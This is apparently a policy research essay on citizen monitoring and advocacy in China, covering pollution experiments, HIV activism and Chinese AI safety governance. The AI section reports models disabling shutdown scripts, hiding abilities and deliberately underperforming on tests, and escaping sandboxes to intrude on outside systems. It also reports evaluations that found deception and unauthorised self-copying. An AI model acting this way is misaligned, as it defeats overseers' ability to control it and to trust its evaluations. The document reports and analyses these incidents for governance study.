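In Jiangsu, informing officials worked, but informing the public did not. With the factories, public complaints worked better than private ones. The difference in audience helps reconcile these findings. Residents learned about a river from the posters and were left to decide whether to act. On Weibo, complainants asked a named regulator to deal with a named factory, and other people could see whether the regulator replied. Most of the river officials interviewed said they worried about public complaints, but the posters produced few.

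Officials also started with different information. Nobody above the local government had regular data on the small rivers, so provincial authorities learned something new from the volunteers' reports. The factory regulators already had hourly readings, so they learned from a private complaint only that one more person had noticed the pollution, whereas a public complaint added the risk that many others would notice too.

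One part of the factory experiment supports this explanation. Volunteers warned in half of their private Weibo messages that they would complain to a higher level of government if the regulator did nothing. The warning made no measurable difference. Higher officials could already see the emissions data, so a complaint would have told them little. Regulators may also not have believed a threat from a stranger.

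A group with data that the authorities lack should therefore send it to several levels of government. If the regulator has the data and does nothing, the group will probably achieve more by asking for action in public. This advice rests on a comparison between separate experiments, and nobody has tested public Weibo posts about rivers or quarterly private reports about factories. The Jiangsu study shared its results with the public on posters that few people noticed. 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Citizen monitoring in China improves local water quality*, therefore draws too broad a lesson when it advises NGOs that sharing their results with the public will not get water cleaned up in the short term.

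The factory results also complicate Buntaine's earlier conclusion that NGOs must not increase discontent. He and his colleagues now think that public complaints made regulators worry less about economic growth and more about unrest. The volunteers did not organise anybody, and their posts did not lead other citizens to file more complaints. But the posts seem to have worked because officials feared the kind of collective action the volunteers had to avoid.

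### Four conditions for success

The successful monitoring in all three experiments met the same four conditions:

1. The central government had published a standard.
2. Outsiders could measure whether somebody met it.
3. The target was below the central government.
4. Officials accepted the channel that the monitors used.

A published standard lets a monitor hold officials to a promise the state has already made. The city ratings used the disclosure rules, the river scores used a national water standard, and the complaints used each plant's legal limits. But a standard is little help if the central government does not want anyone to enforce it. In all three cases, the central government had made pollution a priority and could punish local officials who ignored it.

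Measurements shift a dispute from who is to blame to how much pollution there is, which a higher official can check without trusting the NGO. But having measurements does not keep an NGO's members safe from the state, and state security officers detained Liu Shu even though her group in Hunan had them.

The monitoring targeted bodies such as city bureaus and factories, so the central government could take credit for the improvement. Nobody in these experiments rated the environment ministry itself. Anderson and colleagues mention that the authorities shut down NGOs that had done similar monitoring but had also criticised the central government.

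The accepted channels were unusually clear. The ministry ran a pollution hotline and required every city's environment bureau to open Weibo and WeChat accounts for the public, but using these channels is not always safe. *Spatial Analysis of Citizens' Environmental Complaints in China* cites a report that a man in Henan province was beaten in early 2021 after he phoned a hotline about a factory's emissions at midnight, and it calls for better protection of complainants' identities.

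All the successful monitoring met all four conditions, so we cannot tell from the experiments which conditions are necessary. The conditions also do not guarantee success. The city ratings appeared to work least well where large companies dominated the local economy, although the sample was too small to be sure.

### Two imagined audits of AI

Suppose a university laboratory in China asks a company's public chatbot 1,000 questions designed to make it reveal strangers' phone numbers, and counts how often it does. Suppose also that a small NGO wants to find out how often a city's police cameras identify the wrong person. Both audits count an AI system's mistakes, but they do not meet the same conditions.

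| Condition | Chatbot that leaks personal data | Police facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Published central standard | Met | Doubtful |
| Measurable outcome | Met | Met only with police records |
| Target below the central government | Met | Partly met |
| Officially accepted channel | Met if the company invites the test, otherwise unclear | Probably not met |

The chatbot test resembles the river monitoring. China's rules for generative AI treat the disclosure of personal information as a risk, anyone with an account could repeat the questions, and the company is not part of the central government. Developers largely test their own models, much as local governments report on their own rivers, so the laboratory might tell the regulator something new. The resemblance is weakest in the channel for outside testing, because developers may commission outside assessments, but this does not protect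 a laboratory that tests a model without being invited. The company may also be very important to the country's plans for AI, and a regulator who already knew about the leaks might prefer not to act. The factory experiment suggests that publicity would then help more than another private report, though publicity would also expose the laboratory to more risk.

These conditions would be harder to meet in a test for loss of control. The regulator's scenario of runaway AI describes a danger but does not specify which test result would count as a failure. The laboratory might also need the company's help to run the model without its usual safeguards.

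The accuracy of police facial recognition is easy to measure in principle. A system might scan a million people a day, ten of whom the police are looking for. If it recognises nine of the ten and wrongly matches one in every thousand of the others, it produces about 1,009 alerts, more than 99 per cent of them false. An auditor could calculate that share in an afternoon from police records of the alerts and their outcomes. An auditor without those records has no equivalent of the cheap kits that volunteers use to test river water.

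The auditor would also need a central government rule on how many wrong matches are too many. Chinese privacy rules seldom protect people from the government, as Daum pointed out, so the auditor may find little to cite. Beijing might want to know if a city police force, which ranks below it, was wasting officers' time on false alerts. But if the auditor questioned whether the police should be scanning everyone at all, that would challenge national policy. The environment ministry also had reasons to welcome outsiders who found dirty rivers, but here the NGO would have to ask the police for evidence of their own mistakes.

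## HIV groups in China: services allowed, blame punished

The pollution experiments avoided cases in which an honest report would incriminate the officials who received it. China's HIV epidemic produced many such cases because health departments helped cause part of it. Some people cared for patients while others asked who had infected them, so we can compare two kinds of work on the same disease.

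### How farmers caught HIV

Drug companies make medicines from plasma, the liquid part of blood. In the early 1990s, collection stations in Henan, a poor province in central China, paid farmers for their plasma. *HIV-Infected Former Plasma Donors in Rural Central China* (Dou, Chen and colleagues, 2010) reports that the stations took whole blood, removed the plasma, and pooled the leftover red cells of donors with the same blood type. They then returned a share of the cells to each donor, so that donors could sell again soon without becoming anaemic.

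The pooling made the trade very dangerous. If one donor in 100 has HIV and ten people share each pool, a farmer has about a 9 per cent chance of receiving contaminated cells at each sale. A farmer who sells 20 times has about an 84 per cent chance of receiving them at least once, even if no other donor catches the virus.

HIV infections peaked around 1994, and commercial blood collection became illegal in 1996. Local health departments had run many of the collection stations and urged farmers to use them, according to Human Rights Watch's *Locked Doors* (2003). After the official stations closed, illegal collectors known as "blood heads" kept buying blood for several years.

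Estimates of the number of victims vary widely. Dou and colleagues, most of whom worked for Chinese state health bodies, found 37,084 infected former donors in national databases, almost 80 per cent of them from Henan. The databases leave out people who died before mass screening in 2004. Human Rights Watch thought perhaps a million people had caught HIV in Henan alone, while the Chinese government estimated 250,000 across seven provinces in a 2003 grant application.

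Early deaths are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Dou and colleagues estimate that half of the untreated donors lived more than 13 years after infection, although they say this figure is too high because it also leaves out people who died early. The screening may have missed many survivors, or the activists' estimates may be much too large. An independent investigation might have settled the question, but the national government ignored calls for one.

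### From concealment to free treatment

Wan Yanhai, an AIDS activist in Beijing, wrote that the national government had known since 1995 that many blood sellers were catching HIV. In Henan, health and Party officials pressured doctors who spoke out. A pseudonymous activist alleged that the head of the provincial health bureau, whose relatives ran blood collection stations, had suppressed a 1996 study of the infections. Reporters who investigated risked arrest or dismissal.

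This secrecy spread the disease further, because hospitals gave infected blood to patients who knew nothing of the danger. Dou and colleagues credit the government with quickly closing the stations once it knew about the virus. Their data show a sharp drop in plasma sales in 1996, but most infected donors learned their status only in 2004.

In August 2001, a vice minister of health admitted that illegal blood collection had spread HIV and that some local officials had been involved. The larger change followed the 2003 epidemic of SARS, a lung disease that officials also concealed at first. *AIDS epidemic at age 25 and control efforts in China* treats SARS as a wake-up call. On 1 December 2003, the government announced the "Four Frees and One Care" policy, which promised free HIV drugs for rural and poor patients, free testing, free treatment to protect newborns, free schooling for AIDS orphans,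 and care for affected families.

SARS probably sped up a change that had already begun. The State Council had published an AIDS action plan in 2001, infected farmers were protesting, and China was seeking foreign money for its HIV programmes. In August 2003, after the outbreak, Human Rights Watch still thought Beijing gave HIV a much lower priority than SARS.

The new policy saved many lives. In the study by Dou and colleagues, untreated AIDS patients were almost five times as likely to die as treated patients. But the government could hand out drugs without naming the officials who had made people ill.

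### Caring for patients and asking who infected them

Community groups could reach drug users, sex workers and gay men who avoided officials. *Securitizing HIV/AIDS* (Lo 2018) notes that the government encouraged health NGOs because they could fill gaps in its services. In 2002 the government officially recognised the Mangrove Support Group, a semi-underground network of people with HIV, which then opened an office in the back hallway of a Beijing hospital. Near Kunming, county officials supported a group of people with HIV who lived together in an old factory.

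Farmers in Henan who demanded treatment and an explanation fared worse. Local officials met some protesters and detained others. In late June 2003, after an unruly protest in Xiongqiao, hundreds of police raided the village, beat residents and detained 13 people.

Officials were also at risk. That August, police arrested Ma Shiwen, deputy director of Henan's disease control centre. The Advocate (2003) reported that they suspected him of leaking documents about the scandal to an AIDS group.

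Some victims won compensation, usually from a single hospital. A court in Hebei province awarded a family 362,042 yuan, about US$45,000, after a mother caught HIV from a transfusion. Asia Catalyst's *AIDS Blood Scandals* (2007) proposed a national compensation fund. This was a much larger step, because the government would have had to decide how many people qualified, which would have come close to counting the victims of its own health departments.

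Human Rights Watch found that local governments generally permitted projects that stayed quiet and avoided confrontation, whereas activists thought that trying to hold officials accountable would get them into trouble. But officials sometimes suppressed services too. Police in Leshan, Sichuan, raided a methadone programme and arrested the drug users who had come for help. In 2003 the activist Li Dan opened a small orphanage in Henan for children affected by AIDS, and Human Rights Watch later documented its violent closure. Police had already interrogated Li for filming a documentary about the province's epidemic, so the closure may have had more to do with his reputation than with the orphanage itself.

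### Gao Yaojie and Wan Yanhai

Gao Yaojie, a retired gynaecologist in Henan, both cared for patients and exposed the scandal. In 1996 she met a woman who had caught HIV from a transfusion, and realised that a contaminated blood bank must have infected others. She took food, clothes and medicine to villages, and told reporters what she saw.

National and Henan officials treated Gao Yaojie, a doctor and AIDS whistleblower, differently. In 2001 the national education ministry gave her an award, but Henan officials forbade her to collect it in Beijing. In 2007 they confined her to her home for about 20 days to stop her from collecting another award in the United States. Newsday (2023) recounts that the central government overruled them, and Hong Kong Free Press' *Chinese dissident doctor and AIDS whistleblower Gao Yaojie dies aged 95* (2023) reports that President Hu Jintao intervened. Gao still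 left for the United States in 2009 and died there in 2023.

Her treatment fits the theory that central leaders value criticism of local officials, but it also shows that this may not help the critic much. Beijing let her travel but left her living under the officials she had accused.

Wan had fewer protectors. He ran Aizhi Action, a registered group whose website and newsletter became important sources on the epidemic in Henan. In 2002 state security officers held him for a month after he circulated a confidential Henan government report on the epidemic. He moved to the United States in 2010 and told Upstream Journal that the harassment he and his institute faced was typical for Chinese NGOs.

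The institute carried on without him for a time. In November 2010 it distributed an open letter from a former health official who condemned the handling of the scandal (Associated Press, 2010). Four years later Wan said in Radio Free Asia's *China Probes Henan AIDS Scandal, 20 Years Later* that the Communist Party had sent inspection teams to Henan to investigate the epidemic's causes. If he was right, the Party was willing to look into some of the activists' questions itself, long after it had driven away the best-known activists.

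### The Global Fund's condition

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gives countries money but leaves them to run the programmes. In return, according to *Global Fund China Legacy* (2014), each country must form a committee to prepare its application and coordinate the work, and communities affected by the disease must take part. Chinese health officials who wanted the money therefore had to work with groups they could otherwise have ignored.

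The Fund rejected China's HIV application in 2002, partly because the plan did too little to involve communities. In April 2006, Chinese NGOs openly elected their own representative to the committee. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Global Fund, China, and Civil Society* credits the Fund's rules with rapid growth in health NGOs.

China had promised community groups 35 per cent of a US$283 million HIV grant, or about US$99 million. A watchdog called Global Fund Watch calculated that NGOs received less than 11 per cent, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *In grant dispute, AIDS funds frozen for China* (2011). Chinese officials replied that many groups could not be trusted to spend the money properly. China Development Brief's *How is the Freeze on Global Fund Funding to China Affecting Grassroots* describes letters in which the groups complained to the Global Fund.

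The Fund froze the HIV grant in November 2010 and its other grants to China in May 2011. The Associated Press (2011) called the decision a rebuke to a government then cracking down on activists of every kind. But the role of community groups was only part of the reason. Parry (2011) explains in *The Global Fund resumes grants to China* that the wider freeze followed an investigation into how the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, which received the grants, managed money it passed on to other bodies.

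In August 2011 the Fund lifted the freeze. Aidspan (2011), a group that monitors the Fund, reported that the Chinese side had agreed to give community groups 25 per cent of the HIV grant and let a separate body manage their share. The health minister had also met some of the groups and promised to help them. Wang Long, who led a network of more than 130 HIV groups, told the Associated Press that the dispute had pushed the government to change its attitude.

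The groups settled for less than the original promise but more than twice what the watchdog said they had been getting. Unlike the donors who stayed in Vietnam's energy programme after the arrests there, the Fund had made participation a condition of the grant and could check compliance by adding up payments. But the concessions concerned who would deliver services, and nobody in Henan was held accountable for the infections.

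### Dependence on officials and donors

Most gay and lesbian organisations worked on HIV because foreign donors would pay for HIV prevention and the state accepted it as a subject. Hildebrandt's 2013 book *Social Organizations and the Authoritarian State in China* compares such groups with environmental and HIV organisations. He describes the groups and the state as codependent. The groups adapt to what central and local governments want and help solve social problems, which strengthens the state.

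Difficulty registering added to the groups' dependence. The national AIDS plan for 2011–2015 urged local officials to help HIV groups register, but China Development Brief's *The Expectations and Realities of NGO Registration* found little progress. It noted that one Global Fund programme, which the Chinese government managed, was paying almost 1,000 community groups.

Foreign grants for local projects in Yunnan province usually went through a state agency, and activists told Human Rights Watch that the agencies kept some or all of the money. One volunteer, whom the organisation calls Kong, set up a home where about ten AIDS patients grew vegetables and made crafts to sell. A foundation awarded him a grant but paid the money to the local health bureau, which gave him a few thousand yuan for rent and never passed on the rest. A group that gets its funding through the health bureau could lose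 it by investigating the bureau.

Wright, reviewing Hildebrandt's book, notes that groups relied on personal ties with officials, so a conflict looked like a private quarrel rather than a failure of the political system. Hildebrandt considered the groups' long-term future "bleak" and thought they were unlikely to work together. Because he chose groups that were already successful, his sample may be weaker evidence about groups that made bolder demands and did not survive.

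Some HIV groups did work together, however, including those in Wang's network and in the China Women's Network against AIDS, a national body formed in 2009. China Development Brief's *The China Women’s Network against AIDS* places the women's network "between donors and the grassroots", which suggests such cooperation depended partly on donors' money.

That money did not last. In a later paper, Hildebrandt describes a "success paradox": China had controlled HIV well enough, and grown rich enough, that donors were moving to other countries and problems. Gay groups that had grown on HIV grants had to find another way to survive. In 2015 the Chinese government set up its own fund for NGOs working on HIV. This kept some services going, but it could not replace the Global Fund as an outside authority to which groups could complain about Chinese officials.

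HIV organisations were still active in spring 2023. *A Post-Covid Spring Has Come* lists them among the advocacy groups that were then holding public events and meeting officials. Its author had followed many of these groups for two decades, so the observation shows that experienced groups could last but gives little indication of how many others had closed.

### Yirenping's lawsuits

From 2006, the Beijing Yirenping Centre went to court to defend people with hepatitis B, HIV and disabilities against discrimination. A typical campaign began when an employer rejected someone because of a blood test. Yirenping helped the person sue, drew reporters' attention to the case and pressed officials to change the rules that had allowed the rejection.

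Some of Yirenping's methods were surprisingly public. *The Yirenping Experience*, the organisation's own account, describes a street performance about hepatitis B that attracted a large crowd and television cameras. A major Chinese website republished a Hong Kong newspaper's report of it, and the plaintiffs soon obtained compensation. The organisation counted at least 15 national laws and rules that, in 2003, restricted the work or education of nearly 120 million carriers of the virus. Most of these restrictions had changed by 2010, and Yirenping gives its lawsuits much of the credit. They may well deserve some, but the account does not show what health officials would have done without them.

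For years the authorities largely tolerated these lawsuits. The defendants were mostly employers, the plaintiffs relied on existing law, and the government could adopt the reforms without admitting that it had made anybody ill. A Chinese group that sued companies over biased hiring software could have the same advantages.

In March 2015, police detained five women's rights activists shortly before International Women's Day, and Yirenping campaigned for their release. Later that month, officers raided Yirenping's office before dawn and took computers and financial documents. Co-founder Lu Jun attributed the raid to the campaign and a wider crackdown on NGOs, according to Fox News (2015). Asian Legal Business reported that the foreign ministry said Yirenping must answer for "breaking the law".

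On 12 June police detained Guo Bin and Yang Zhanqing, who had both worked with Yirenping, on suspicion of "illegal business operations". Amnesty International's *Two Activists Released in China* (2015) reports that they were freed a month later and that their link with the organisation was believed to be the only reason for the arrests. Guo had run Yirenping's office in Henan's capital from 2007 to 2009 and overseen many of its hepatitis B lawsuits.

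Yirenping had taken a new risk when it defended people in police custody, because it was now opposing the security apparatus instead of an employer. That may explain the timing of the raid, but the state had also become less tolerant. Amnesty International (2015) describes how pressure from the authorities closed two other organisations in the same period: a women's group whose director was among the detained activists, and the Transition Institute, which researched social and economic issues.

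## AI risks that can be raised in China

In 2015, the year police raided Yirenping's office, the Peking University computer scientist Huang Tiejun published an article about a machine "superbrain" that could surpass the human brain. He saw no fundamental barrier to building one. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that humanity might meet devils instead of angels. Writing about the subject did not visibly harm his career, and he went on to lead the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory that opened in 2018.

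In 2021 Huang and six other researchers wrote one of the first substantial Chinese papers on the dangers of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. They named three sources of danger: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* finds the paper muddled. For example, Huang's team treats machine consciousness both as a goal and as something that helps a machine evade control. But the team was working on much the same problems as Western researchers.

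The essay also suggests why scientists could discuss these problems openly. Chinese experts seldom contradict a settled Party position in public, but they have considerable freedom to comment on their own field before the leadership has taken a position. Warning about loss of control was also politically safer because nobody had yet lost control of a powerful AI system, and so the warning accused no one. Infected farmers in Henan, by contrast, could name the officials who had run the blood stations.

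### How loss of control became official language

In 2021, an advisory body to the Ministry of Science and Technology, chaired by State Council adviser Xue Lan, published ethical norms for AI. The norms included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes this as the first significant appearance of concerns about human control of AI in Chinese policy.

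Regulators issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and chatbots in 2023. According to Singer and colleagues, their immediate priority was "content security", which meant keeping AI output within the Party's limits on information.

Foreign contacts then gave the scientists' warnings more weight. In May 2023, several prominent Chinese academics signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That November, at the Bletchley Park summit in England, the Chinese government joined 28 others in a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Meanwhile, researchers in China were building tests such as SALAD-Bench, which measures whether a model will help with chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

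In July 2024 the Party's leaders met for the Third Plenum, which set economic and social policy for the next five years. Their decision called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* but did not specify which risks it should cover. The official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". A senior official in Jiangsu province then wrote in *People's Daily* that the country needed research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. Because the decision named no particular risk, he could promote one he chose as a way to carry it out.

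The leaders soon became more specific. In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Xi Jinping repeated those calls in Shanghai in July 2026 and asked for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute, compiled the memo to show that China wants to cooperate, so it contains little evidence against that view.

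Xi's demand that AI remain under human control closely resembles the sentence that Xue's committee published five years earlier. The resemblance does not prove that the committee influenced him, since a ruling party has its own reasons to keep control of a technology. The source of the phrase matters less to advocates than Xi's use of it, because researchers who ask for money to study runaway AI can now quote him.

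### Three frameworks in three years

The most detailed official statements come from TC260, a standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. It has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The committee addressed the first one to governments, companies, researchers, "civil organizations" and individuals (English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0*, 2024).

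| Version | Published | Main content on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Some models have already resisted shutdown and hidden abilities from testers |

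Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version of the framework to a "declaration" of goals and principles. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the second version about loss of control over AI and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

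TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now treats loss of control as a present risk as well as a future one. It says that a model pursuing a goal may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide what it can do and refuse instructions. It cites industry reports in which some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. In other reported cases, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of their isolated environment and intruded on real systems outside it.

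The document recognises that models can undermine testing by failing on purpose. If a laboratory gives a model 100 dangerous tasks and it fails 95, the model may be weak, or it may be capable and have failed deliberately.

Officials do not name the developers of the misbehaving models. Both Chinese and American models have misbehaved. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI agents escaped and intruded on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a British testing environment in August. Leaving out names lets officials acknowledge the danger without embarrassing a Chinese company.

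The framework's preface states that models have begun to optimise and improve themselves, speeding up their own development. It asks whether the pace and direction of that development could exceed people's ability to foresee and control it, and calls for vigilance.

The drafters of version 3.0 also call for research into "consensus guidelines" on catastrophic risk, which implies that such guidelines do not exist yet. An earlier version included the same call. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260 had by then acknowledged two routes to catastrophe: people using AI to build weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. But the sentence in version 3.0 that mentions catastrophic risk also describes promoting AI innovation as the first priority.

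The drafters' criticism of closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, is unusually close to a demand for accountability. They object that the developer alone designs the safeguards, that the rules are opaque and that outsiders can hardly audit them. It also suits Chinese industry, because many of China's leading developers release open models while their main American rivals do not. The drafters admit that users can strip the safeguards from an open model and that its developer cannot repair every copy. An advocate could cite the criticism of closed models to argue for outside audits, but it gives nobody a right to conduct one.

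Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is not mandatory but serves as a benchmark that regulators may follow. It still carries official weight because the regulator's own data and technology centre helped draft it, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

Some of these ideas are becoming firmer rules. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports a new clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law. In November 2026 officials were preparing safety standards to cover AI from development to deployment but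 had published no timetable, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a machine-written digest of news reports.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, and some Chinese experts wanted a Chinese counterpart. Singer and colleagues credit four people in particular with building one.

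Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, brought scientific prestige. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that researchers had found a way to create "a new species" far more powerful than people, and that humanity would be "eliminated" if it did nothing. He also helps convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Xue Lan knew how Chinese policy is made. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, had led work on a set of AI principles as early as 2019 and became the project's public advocate. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had served on a United Nations advisory body on AI and warned the Security Council about human extinction.

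These policy entrepreneurs had rivals. After the Third Plenum, groups in both Beijing and Shanghai tried to become the national institute, and several websites claimed to represent one. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later led a city institute, Beijing-AISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association finally appeared in February 2025, at an event alongside an AI summit in Paris.

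The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy. With a network, the government did not have to choose between the competing groups, and the Party could decide later which body, if any, should supervise frontier AI. Canada, France and India had already spread the work of their institutes across existing organisations, so the Chinese design was not unusual.

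One member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little obvious connection with AI safety. It belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or may be there to argue for development among the many people who worry about safety.

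In 2025 the Chinese association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. Britain's institute, which tests models, started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Singer and colleagues conclude that the Chinese association's main role was to represent China in discussions with foreign institutes and to advise the government. Its name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

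This arrangement gave the government a place in discussions outside the United Nations, its usual venue, without subjecting Chinese companies to new tests. It gave the experts official backing for a cause that most Chinese policymakers rank below economic growth. Singer and colleagues think that the experts genuinely fear catastrophe, but that the government probably backed them mainly to gain a role in global AI governance.

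The association's foreign role has limits too. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American trade with listed organisations. The listing does not forbid conversation, but American researchers are wary of technical work with BAAI because the boundaries are unclear.

In July 2025 the association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports that the head of a state-affiliated think tank warned at the session that AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Chinese companies also renewed their 2024 safety pledge under the association's name, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, signed the 2024 pledge but not the renewed one.

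AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, which Singer and his co-authors wrote after the conference, calls the association more of a platform for engagement than the supervision system the Third Plenum promised. They expected its influence to come mainly through its members, and events in 2026 partly bear this out. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes a new standards group on AI safety that first met on 31 March. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the group, and Wei Kai of CAICT is a vice-chair. Both are among the association's leaders. Another vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, so people who worry about runaway AI now set standards together with a police research institute.

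### Who tests Chinese models

Since before that appointment, Zhou has argued that safety should advance as fast as capability. He calls this the "AI-45° Law" because equal progress on both would trace a 45-degree line on a graph.

In July 2025 Zhou's laboratory published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The researchers looked for abilities such as strategic deception, conducting AI research without supervision, and helping someone make chemical or biological weapons. They used Inspect, software from the British institute, so foreigners can more easily compare these methods with their own.

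For each danger, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an intolerable risk. A model below the yellow line can go into ordinary use with continued monitoring. One that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment. In the first round of tests, no model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or for copying themselves to another computer without permission, and most models crossed it for their ability to persuade people.

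Concordia AI also runs its own platform for monitoring and comparing models from different developers. The headlines in its *AI Safety in China* have become less reassuring. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched the new version of the platform at the World AI Conference, which the central government supports, so an organisation outside the state could publish unflattering results about AI companies and keep its place at an official event.

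Concordia AI calls itself a social enterprise, a business with a public purpose, which is not one of the three kinds of NGO in Chinese law. The label does not show who funds its work. Its funding matters because Chinese officials are suspicious of foreign grants, while a tester paid by developers would have a reason to judge them leniently. Concordia AI also writes the most regular English-language newsletter on Chinese AI safety, so foreigners often learn about the field from one of its participants.

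State bodies test models too. According to Singer and colleagues, CAICT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory test for problems ranging from output that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the work is sometimes unclear. Beijing-AISI also appears to test Chinese models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, July 2026) reported that the authorities had begun to build a state benchmark that would cover problems such as data leaks and false answers.

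The consequences of a bad result depend heavily on the kind of test.

| Bad result | Who set the standard | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot fails the content test | The state | It cannot complete the filing that it needs for a legal launch |
| A model crosses a yellow or red line | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Their framework recommends stronger safeguards or suspension |
| A model scores badly on the monitoring platform | Concordia AI | Publicity |

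The laboratory cannot order another company to suspend a model. Companies have made their own promises, but AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed a set of international safety commitments in Seoul or later had fulfilled them. Compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

Some developers seem to have since become more careful. Concordia AI's headlines mention a staged release of GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and new limits on Kimi's use in cyberattacks in October. The limits came roughly two months after the British institute's findings about Kimi K3, and Moonshot may have been responding to them, to pressure from Chinese officials or to its customers.

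Chinese regulators have focused on more familiar problems. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes that year's stricter enforcement to requirements for labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular industries. An advocate who wants companies to face consequences for dangerous capabilities is therefore asking the state to extend its existing enforcement system.

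### Capacity building

AI capacity building threatens nobody in power, and it has become a regular part of Chinese diplomacy. On 1 July 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in this area. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it. The resolution encourages countries to help developing nations share in the benefits of AI, but it is not binding and does not cover military uses.

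In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which stresses that AI capacity should be widely shared, and Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Later, in New York, he announced an initiative to help spread the practical use of AI abroad. Version 3.0 of the safety framework presents the new organisation as a platform for cooperation on safety as well.

Safety advocates can attach some of their own aims to these programmes. The document that the China AI Safety and Development Association presented in Paris urged leading countries to help others with infrastructure, training and platforms for safety testing. A Chinese laboratory could, for example, teach a foreign health ministry to check whether a medical chatbot recommends dangerous doses. The ministry would learn a useful skill, the laboratory would gain experience, and Chinese diplomats would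 earn goodwill. A Chinese company would also benefit if the ministry later bought its model.

None of these people would have to answer to the patients. The Paris document calls for "accountable" cooperation, but its proposals under that heading are about sharing information among research institutions, companies and governments. They include no way for a citizen to challenge a decision.

Capacity building can also strengthen a government against its own people. Training police officers to run a facial recognition system, for example, increases both the country's capacity and the state's power to watch its citizens. Ryan and colleagues, writing for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describe China as the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. A foreign safety group that joins such a programme would need to know who chooses the trainees and what they will learn.

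### What the official concern amounts to

The Carnegie researchers and their critics agree more than their conclusions suggest. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that China's leaders put growth first and that rigorous testing of Chinese models had not become policy by mid-2025. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, who is much more sceptical, accepts that scientists and officials on both sides are right to discuss catastrophic risk. They disagree mainly about whether that discussion reflects a shared idea of safety.

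The case for sincerity is strongest for the scientists. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that many of their warnings come from speeches given in Chinese to audiences in China and not promoted abroad. This would be a poor way to deceive foreigners. Some scientists may still exaggerate. Zhang Bo, for instance, is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, and others may enjoy being seen as far-sighted.

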